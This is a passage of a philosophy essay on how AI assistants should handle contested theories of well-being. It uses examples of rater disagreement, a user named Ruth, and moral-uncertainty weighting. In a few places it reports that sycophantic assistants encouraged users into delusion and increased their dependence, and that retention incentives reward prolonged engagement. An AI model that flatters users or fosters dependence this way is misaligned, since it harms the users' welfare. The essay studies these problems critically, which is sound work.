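Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores. If 60 per cent of the choices favour the first reply, the best-fitting gap between them is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every grader were unsure about Tom and chose the first reply six times out of ten. The scores therefore don't distinguish a firm conflict between two views of friendship from a single view with some noise.

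Lena's two friends give a similar result. One scores posts A and B at 28 and 25, and the other scores them at 12 and 13, so the averages are 20 for A and 19 for B. An assistant trained on these averages would tell Lena that A was slightly better for her. Neither friend believes this, since one thinks A is better by three points and the other thinks B is better by one. The second friend's opinion also counted for less in the average, because his weights add up to 2 instead of 4, which made his scores smaller.

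A developer might discard the conversations on which graders disagree. The remaining labels would be more reliable, and the reported rate of agreement would rise. But testing the assistant only on the remaining conversations would leave out people like Tom.

When a written document replaces human graders, the problem arises in applying the document. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training examples and to rank responses. If a model does the ranking, there is no split vote among graders to hide. But if the text leaves open how much Tom's considered preference counts against the value of friendship, the model must still rank one reply higher, and that choice may be hard to find afterwards.

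Combining judgements can still be useful. Most requests have nothing to do with anyone's view of a good life, and averaging reduces the effect of careless grading. A developer can also keep each grader's choices and reasons, and check whether disagreements repeatedly split the graders into the same groups.

### What users like now and how they fare later

Users rate assistants too, usually by showing whether they liked a reply. Anderson and colleagues argue that these ratings are a poor guide when people ask about relationships or hard decisions. They describe a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but hearing it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. A rating of any single reply won't show this.

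Anderson and colleagues cite several studies in support. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering models made users more dependent on the system and less willing to act for others' benefit. Anderson and colleagues also point to press accounts of users who lost sleep and became increasingly deluded while an assistant kept encouraging them, in some cases until their families called emergency services.

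Some of these findings are better evidence than others about what is good for a person. The press accounts describe harm on almost any theory of well-being, though they can't show how often it happens. Luettgau's result suggests that willingness to follow advice is weak evidence that the advice helps, but not that a blunter assistant would have helped more. The decline in intentions to help others may be morally bad without being bad for the user. A perfectionist might think it is bad for her too, while for a hedonist that depends on how it affected her enjoyment.

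A conflict between a user's rating of a reply today and how she fares next month is mostly a factual matter. A hedonist who adds up pleasure over a whole life has as much reason as anyone to distrust a reply that pleases a user now but makes her miserable later. Anderson and colleagues introduce well-being with examples of this kind: a woman in labour, an athlete who trains through discomfort, and a smoker who worries about his health. A hedonist can explain why each should look beyond the present moment.

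Choosing what to measure in March is harder. Anderson and colleagues suggest long-term outcomes such as less regret, progress towards goals, better self-regulation, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Darwall's novelist would score badly on accurate beliefs, however happy his illusion made him, so anyone who counts them as good in themselves has sided with one of his two friends. Anderson and colleagues also recommend established questionnaires, including a life-satisfaction scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures several aspects of flourishing. An assistant could improve people's relationships while leaving them less satisfied overall, so developers who chose different questionnaires would train it in different directions.

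Regret seems a more neutral measure, because the user judges the outcome herself. But if she gave up an ambition on an assistant's advice and then stopped wanting it, her lack of regret may reflect an adaptive preference. An assistant could also reduce regret by persuading people that everything had turned out for the best.

### Two proposals from 2026

Two groups of researchers have argued that developers should aim directly at users' long-term good. In *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues compared AI safety work with the history of psychology, which for much of the twentieth century concentrated on illness and had less to offer on what makes a life go well. They think that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has similarly concentrated on preventing harm. An assistant can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or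 waste their time. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

They propose that AI systems should remain safe and actively support human flourishing, which they take to include health, satisfaction with life, meaning, character and close relationships. They accept that what flourishing consists of varies between cultures and individuals, so they don't want one company to define it for everyone. They suggest that communities should be able to adapt systems to their own values, and that many institutions should share oversight of them.

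Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that such a project could become paternalistic if a system had hidden values and pushed users towards them in the name of benevolence. In reply, they distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Some users could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions.

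In their narrower position paper of August 2026, Anderson and colleagues ask every major developer to offer at least one widely available mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being, and that users have to switch on. A user could choose a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or her stated goals, and she could overrule it.

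Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to train such a mode, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty. The second is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is to compare whole conversations by their later results, such as whether users felt clearer or wished they had seen something sooner. The second and third methods may predict outcomes better, but somebody still has to decide beforehand which outcomes are good. Anderson and colleagues recognise this when they say that the objective must be specified separately.

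They consider the objection that a well-being mode would inevitably impose contested values. In reply, they propose letting users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement, and leave it at any time. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can steer people even when the choice is free, and they want auditors to examine the defaults and labels as well.

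Both replies deal well with the worry that an assistant will override its users. They answer the worry about contested values less completely, because consenting to guidance doesn't settle what the guidance should be. Suppose Lena switches on the coach and tells it that she wants to enjoy her life and to achieve her aims. The coach could challenge her for neglecting her aims if she leans towards post A, or for neglecting her enjoyment if she leans towards post B. Either challenge would refer to a goal she had stated, and she could overrule it. But the developer would still have had to train the coach to challenge one choice more readily than the other, or to treat them alike.

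## What do the rival positions imply for an assistant that must act on such a conflict?

A developer deciding how readily an assistant should challenge its users needs some idea of what a challenge would involve. Suppose a user named Ruth talks to an assistant for about two hours every night. She enjoys the conversations, sleeps well and does her job. She used to see her friends twice a week and now sees them about once a month. She knows this and isn't lonely, but she asks the assistant whether the habit is good for her.

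Two advisers, Omar and Beth, know every non-evaluative fact about Ruth, including that she will stay content and that her friends don't hold her absence against her. Omar says the habit is good for her, because she enjoys these evenings more than any others open to her. Beth says it is bad for her, because friendship is good for people even when they don't miss it. The assistant has to say something to Ruth now, even though Omar and Beth could go on arguing for years.

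### What would the assistant be doing if it took a side?

Philosophers developed the rival positions for disputes between people. In the table, each description of the disagreement comes from the position itself, but what the assistant would be doing is inferred from that position.

| Position | What Omar and Beth disagree about | What the assistant does if it takes a side |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive view | What "good for" means | Picks a meaning and reports a fact |
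| Naturalist realism | Which natural property being good for someone is | Backs a theory of what well-being is |
| Non-naturalist realism | A further fact about Ruth's good | Vouches for something nobody can observe |
| Expressivism | What to want for Ruth in so far as one cares for her | Urges an attitude on her |
| Relativism | A claim that is true by Omar's standard and false by Beth's | Applies one standard among several |
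| Error theory | A supposed fact that doesn't exist | Says something false |
| Subjectivism | Whether Ruth's attitudes decide the matter, and which ones | Speaks for Ruth or overrules her |

On the descriptive view, Omar and Beth can both be confident once they explain what they mean. The assistant could tell Ruth that her habit gives her a lot of enjoyment but not much friendship. She would probably ask which she should care about more, and the assistant couldn't answer that by describing her life.

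According to realists, at most one adviser is right, and learning more about Ruth won't show which. Further argument about cases like the experience machine might. Since Omar and Beth are equally well informed, each has some reason to be less sure, and an assistant that took a side with great confidence would be claiming to have settled a question they couldn't. Ruth might also hesitate to take its word, as people do when someone else offers to decide what matters in their lives.

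An expressivist thinks that more facts won't settle the dispute either, though Omar might change his mind if he imagined Ruth's life more vividly. Expressivists find it harder to say how confident Omar should be. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out that how sure we are of a value can differ from how important we think it is. Beth might be only fairly sure that friendship benefits people who don't miss it, but think that if it does, it matters enormously. If her judgement is just a desire, it has a single strength, which can't represent both how sure she is and how much she thinks friendship matters.

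MacAskill and colleagues examine several ways round this problem. One of them, Ridge's, makes a person's certainty depend partly on how strong her desire to follow an ideal adviser is compared with her other desires. Falling in love could then make her less sure of her moral views, simply because her other desires had grown. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that such theories face considerable obstacles, but not that they must fail. Oddly, an assistant that made the judgement but had no attitudes of its own would also be urging Ruth to share the attitudes of the people who trained it.

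A relativist can be certain that the habit is good for Ruth by Omar's standard and bad by Beth's, but Ruth didn't ask about their standards. An error theorist can be as confident that Omar and Beth are both wrong as she is in her theory. An assistant that followed her theory could still tell Ruth what she was likely to enjoy, but not that it was good for her.

Subjectivism, which can be combined with several of the other positions, holds that Ruth's attitudes settle what is good for her. She is content with her evenings but may also want to be someone with close friends, and she may be able to work out by reflection which she cares about more. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, uses "subjectivism" more strictly, for the view that you decide what makes your life go well. In this sense hedonism and most desire theories are objectivist, because Ruth doesn't get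 to decide whether pleasure or a fulfilled desire is good for her. The essay concludes that strict subjectivism is implausible.

### Does metaethics change the advice?

The differences between these positions may not seem to matter to Ruth. Two engineers, a realist and an expressivist, could train identical assistants. Both want the assistant to tell Ruth that her evenings sound pleasant, that she is seeing much less of her friends, and that she might ring one of them. The realist thinks this is good advice because of some fact about what is good for Ruth. The expressivist also calls it good advice, and in doing so expresses a norm. Even an error theorist could approve of the suggestion if she hoped Ruth would see her friends. Nobody could tell from the replies which engineer had trained which assistant. The reasons for being honest with Ruth and leaving the choice to her don't seem to depend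 on metaethics either.

In *How Objectivity Matters*, Enoch argues that metaethics has practical consequences when people are in conflict. If two friends want to spend an afternoon together, but one prefers to play tennis and the other to see a film, neither should insist. They should toss a coin or take turns, because only their preferences differ. If moral disagreements were also just conflicts of attitude, the same principle of impartiality would apply, and people would have to compromise when they ought to stand their ground. Enoch counts this against expressivism and other views that deny the objectivity of morality.

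In Ruth's case, the argument would imply that an expressivist developer should compromise between Omar and Beth, perhaps by training the assistant to praise the habit to half the people who ask and warn the other half against it. A realist developer could side with whichever adviser had the better argument.

*Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, questions whether impartiality requires splitting the difference. Enoch thinks that someone's judging it right to torture a dog is no reason at all to torture it, whereas impartiality implies that it is an outweighed reason. The reviewer replies that the idea behind impartiality is that everyone matters, which doesn't mean that every preference does. An expressivist could say the same about Ruth's advisers, Omar and Beth. It is Ruth's life, and tossing a coin would be fair to them but do nothing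 for her. So an expressivist developer needn't split the difference, but still has to decide which norm to follow.

Metaethics seems to matter more to how an assistant handles doubt. A realist can sensibly ask how likely each theory of well-being is to be true. An expressivist first has to explain what the likelihoods measure, and a relativist doesn't think there is a single truth for them to be about. Ruth might also ask whether there is a right answer to her question. The assistant would take a position in metaethics whether it said "Yes" or "No, it depends on what you value". The engineers' assistants would then need different replies, unless both admitted that philosophers disagree.

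### Leaving it to Ruth

The simplest policy is to defer to Ruth. Omar and Beth both accept that she may spend her evenings as she likes, whatever they think is good for her. The assistant would be paternalistic if it cut Ruth off after an hour, or made its replies duller as the night went on so that she lost interest. Telling her openly that she might be better off with more company wouldn't override her choice, because she could disagree and carry on. Even if Omar is right that the habit is good for Ruth, it doesn't follow that the assistant should encourage it.

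Deferring to Ruth about what is *good* for her is harder. She asked because she hadn't made up her mind, so she has no verdict for the assistant to defer to. The assistant could rely on her values instead. Hersch's *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* discusses a similar proposal for governments by Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius, who think policy should promote whatever its beneficiaries value for their own welfare. They accept that this won't always promote what is actually good for people, but think it is the best we can do because we have no independent way of knowing what that is.

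Hersch objects that we would still need a way to tell which of people's values concern their own welfare. Ruth may value seeing her friends because she thinks it makes her own life better, or because one of them is going through a divorce and needs her. If she can't say which, the assistant would need some view about welfare to work out the reason.

Deferring to contented users also suits the developer. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and customer-retention targets reward continued conversation, even when less of it would be better for the user. A developer therefore has a financial reason to find Omar's view of Ruth convincing, though this doesn't show that the view is wrong.

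### Following one theory

A developer could instead train the assistant to apply a single theory of well-being. Its replies would be consistent, and outsiders could check them against the theory. But if the theory were false, the assistant would give the same kind of bad advice to everyone it misjudged, including people who would have rejected the theory if they had known about it.

Hersch proposes a compromise for governments, on which well-being consists of experiences that a person endorses and that are veridical, meaning they don't rest on an illusion. Ruth's evenings seem to qualify, since she approves of them and knows she is talking to a program. Evenings with her friends would too. But on this account, losing a friendship she doesn't miss seems to matter only because of the experiences she would have had, so the account leaves out part of what Beth cares about.

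Hersch accepts that the compromise misses some things that particular theories count, because it only has to be good enough to guide and justify policy. Ruth could reasonably want more, because she is asking about her own life, and an answer that most theorists could tolerate might still be wrong about her.

### Weighing the theories

A developer who isn't certain of any theory could weight each one by how likely they think it is to be true. MacAskill and colleagues defend this approach for moral decisions when the theories are comparable. They also point out that theories disagree about whether goods such as knowledge benefit people in themselves, but no theory implies that these goods harm people in themselves. Someone who is unsure which theory is true should therefore give them some weight. The same reasoning seems to apply to friendship, so even a developer who was fairly confident in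 hedonism should give Ruth's friendships some weight in themselves.

This would settle the matter if Ruth gave up nothing to see her friends, but she would have to give up evenings she enjoys more. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about vegetarianism, in response to philosophers who had argued that anyone unsure about the ethics of eating meat should avoid it because no moral view forbids eating vegetables. On some views, it is good to bring happy animals into existence, and buying meat from well-treated animals encourages farmers to raise more of them. Both choices then carry a moral risk, and people have to compare the risks.

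To compare Omar's theory with Beth's, we need to put them on a common scale. Suppose Ruth could talk to the assistant every night, cut down to alternate nights, or stop. The developer has 65 per cent credence in hedonism and 35 per cent in a list theory that puts friendship first, and scores each option from 0 to 10 on both theories. Talking on alternate nights would give Ruth half the extra enjoyment but leave plenty of time for her friends, so it scores as well as stopping on the list theory.

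| Option | Hedonism | List theory | Weighted score, ranges matched | Weighted score, variances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | 10 | 0 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| Alternate nights | 5 | 10 | 6.75 | 6.28 |
| Stop | 0 | 10 | 3.50 | 3.03 |

The simplest method treats the two ranges as equal, so that a 10 on one scale counts the same as a 10 on the other. Alternate nights then gets the highest score, 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 10 = 6.75. Ted Lockhart proposed a rule like this for moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that it gives too much influence to theories that place almost every option at the top or the bottom, as this list theory does. They prefer to match the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, because they think this gives each theory "equal say".

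The variance is 16.7 for the hedonist scores and 22.2 for the list theory's. To make them equal, we multiply the list theory's scores by √(16.7 / 22.2), or about 0.87. Alternate nights now scores 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 8.66 = 6.28, so talking every night comes out best. (The book's own examples measure variance across all decisions a person might face, so using only Ruth's three options is a simplification.)

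Neither the developer's credences nor anything about Ruth has changed. If a point on the list theory's scale is worth *k* points on the hedonist's, talking every night beats alternate nights when 0.65 × 5 is greater than 0.35 × 10 × *k*, or when *k* is less than about 0.93. The assistant's advice therefore depends on the value of *k*, and neither Omar nor Beth has argued for one.

MacAskill and colleagues offer variance matching for theories that have no common scale. Hedonism and the list theory may be among them, even though both are about how good things are for Ruth. Another example from MacAskill and colleagues suggests that sharing a subject isn't enough for a common scale. Suppose someone gives an animal's welfare one ten-thousandth of the weight of a human's, and then decides that they count equally. She could raise the weight of animals to match humans or lower the weight of humans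 to match animals. Similarly, someone who gave up the list theory for hedonism could leave the value of pleasure where it was, or decide that pleasure had all the value she used to divide among several goods. Ruth's evenings would matter more in the second case.

An assistant that told Ruth only which option had the highest score would hide all of this from her. The calculation may still be useful to a developer who tries many scales and finds that one option nearly always scores highest, but no option does so here.

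### Telling Ruth what is in dispute

The assistant could instead explain the disagreement to Ruth. It could say that she seems content and sees much less of her friends, and that people who agree on both points still disagree about whether she is losing anything if she doesn't miss her friends. It could then ask which view she finds more convincing.

This is less neutral than it looks. The habit might sound like a problem if the reply began with her friends, and harmless if it began with how well she sleeps. The assistant also has to choose which views to mention, and it would probably leave out the view that only closeness to God benefits people, although some of its users believe this. Hersch argues that attempts to guide policy without a theory of well-being either give too little guidance, rely on a theory after all, or aren't really about well-being. The assistant faces a similar difficulty,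 since Ruth would learn very little from a list of every view, and choosing a few would require some idea of which ones deserved her attention.

But the assistant doesn't have to treat every question as open. If Ruth were sleeping three hours a night and had stopped eating properly, the habit would be bad for her on nearly any theory, and the assistant should tell her so. Ruling things out would be very useful in a conversation with someone who was harming herself in this way, even though Hersch thinks that merely ruling out bad policies is a low standard for an account of well-being.

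A real assistant also knows far less than Omar and Beth. It can't be sure that Ruth will stay content, so it should ask how she is and tell her what people in her position often find. Laukkonen and colleagues report that large surveys in several countries suggest social connectedness is important. That finding matters even on Omar's view if people with few social ties tend to become unhappy later.

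If Ruth then asks what the assistant thinks, repeating both sides would be evasive. The assistant could say which view seems stronger and why, and admit that informed people disagree. On balance this seems the best of the four policies for Ruth, because she can question the assistant's choices, which she couldn't do if it relied on a weighting or a theory she never saw. She could ask what it had left out, or tell it that her friends matter to her in a way it hadn't considered.

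### Does advising millions call for restraint?

A friend would probably just give Ruth an opinion, but an assistant might have reason to be more careful because so many people use it. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If one in a thousand asked a question like Ruth's, that would be more than a million people, and a single assistant might answer a large share of them.

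Advising many people doesn't by itself increase the expected proportion who get bad advice. Suppose a thousand people in Ruth's position each ask a different friend, and each friend independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. About 400 people will get the wrong answer. If they all ask one assistant that has the same chance of being right and gives everyone the same answer, the expected number is still 400, but there is a 40 per cent chance that all thousand get the wrong answer.

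A mistake is harder to notice when everyone makes it. When friends give conflicting advice, people live in different ways and can compare how their lives turn out. If nearly everyone hears Omar's view, few people may be left whose lives would make Beth's view seem attractive. This could worry an expressivist as much as a realist, since people might come to share an attitude just because one company trained it into a popular product.

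These are reasons for an assistant to be careful about pressing a view, but they have limits. If the assistant were right 80 per cent of the time, the expected number of people with the wrong answer would fall to 200, and holding back could leave people worse off. An assistant might be right that often on factual questions, such as how people usually feel after a year with little company, and researchers could check its record. But nobody has a record of who is usually right about the question that divides Omar and Beth.

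Self-help writers also advise millions of people, and nobody expects them to be neutral, but their readers usually choose a book knowing roughly what it recommends. Ruth is asking a general-purpose assistant, in private, about a habit that its developer may profit from. She may also not know that its advice has changed since last month. One update could reverse what a million people hear about their evenings, whereas a friend who changes her mind affects only a few. Anderson and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their tests after each major update and check whether some groups of users get more agreement or disagreement than others.

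Even a restrained assistant has to raise the subject of Ruth's friends, because replying warmly to everyone like her and never mentioning their friends would steer all of them towards Omar's answer. It can say which parts of its reply are judgements about what matters, and stop pressing those judgements once Ruth has understood and disagreed.
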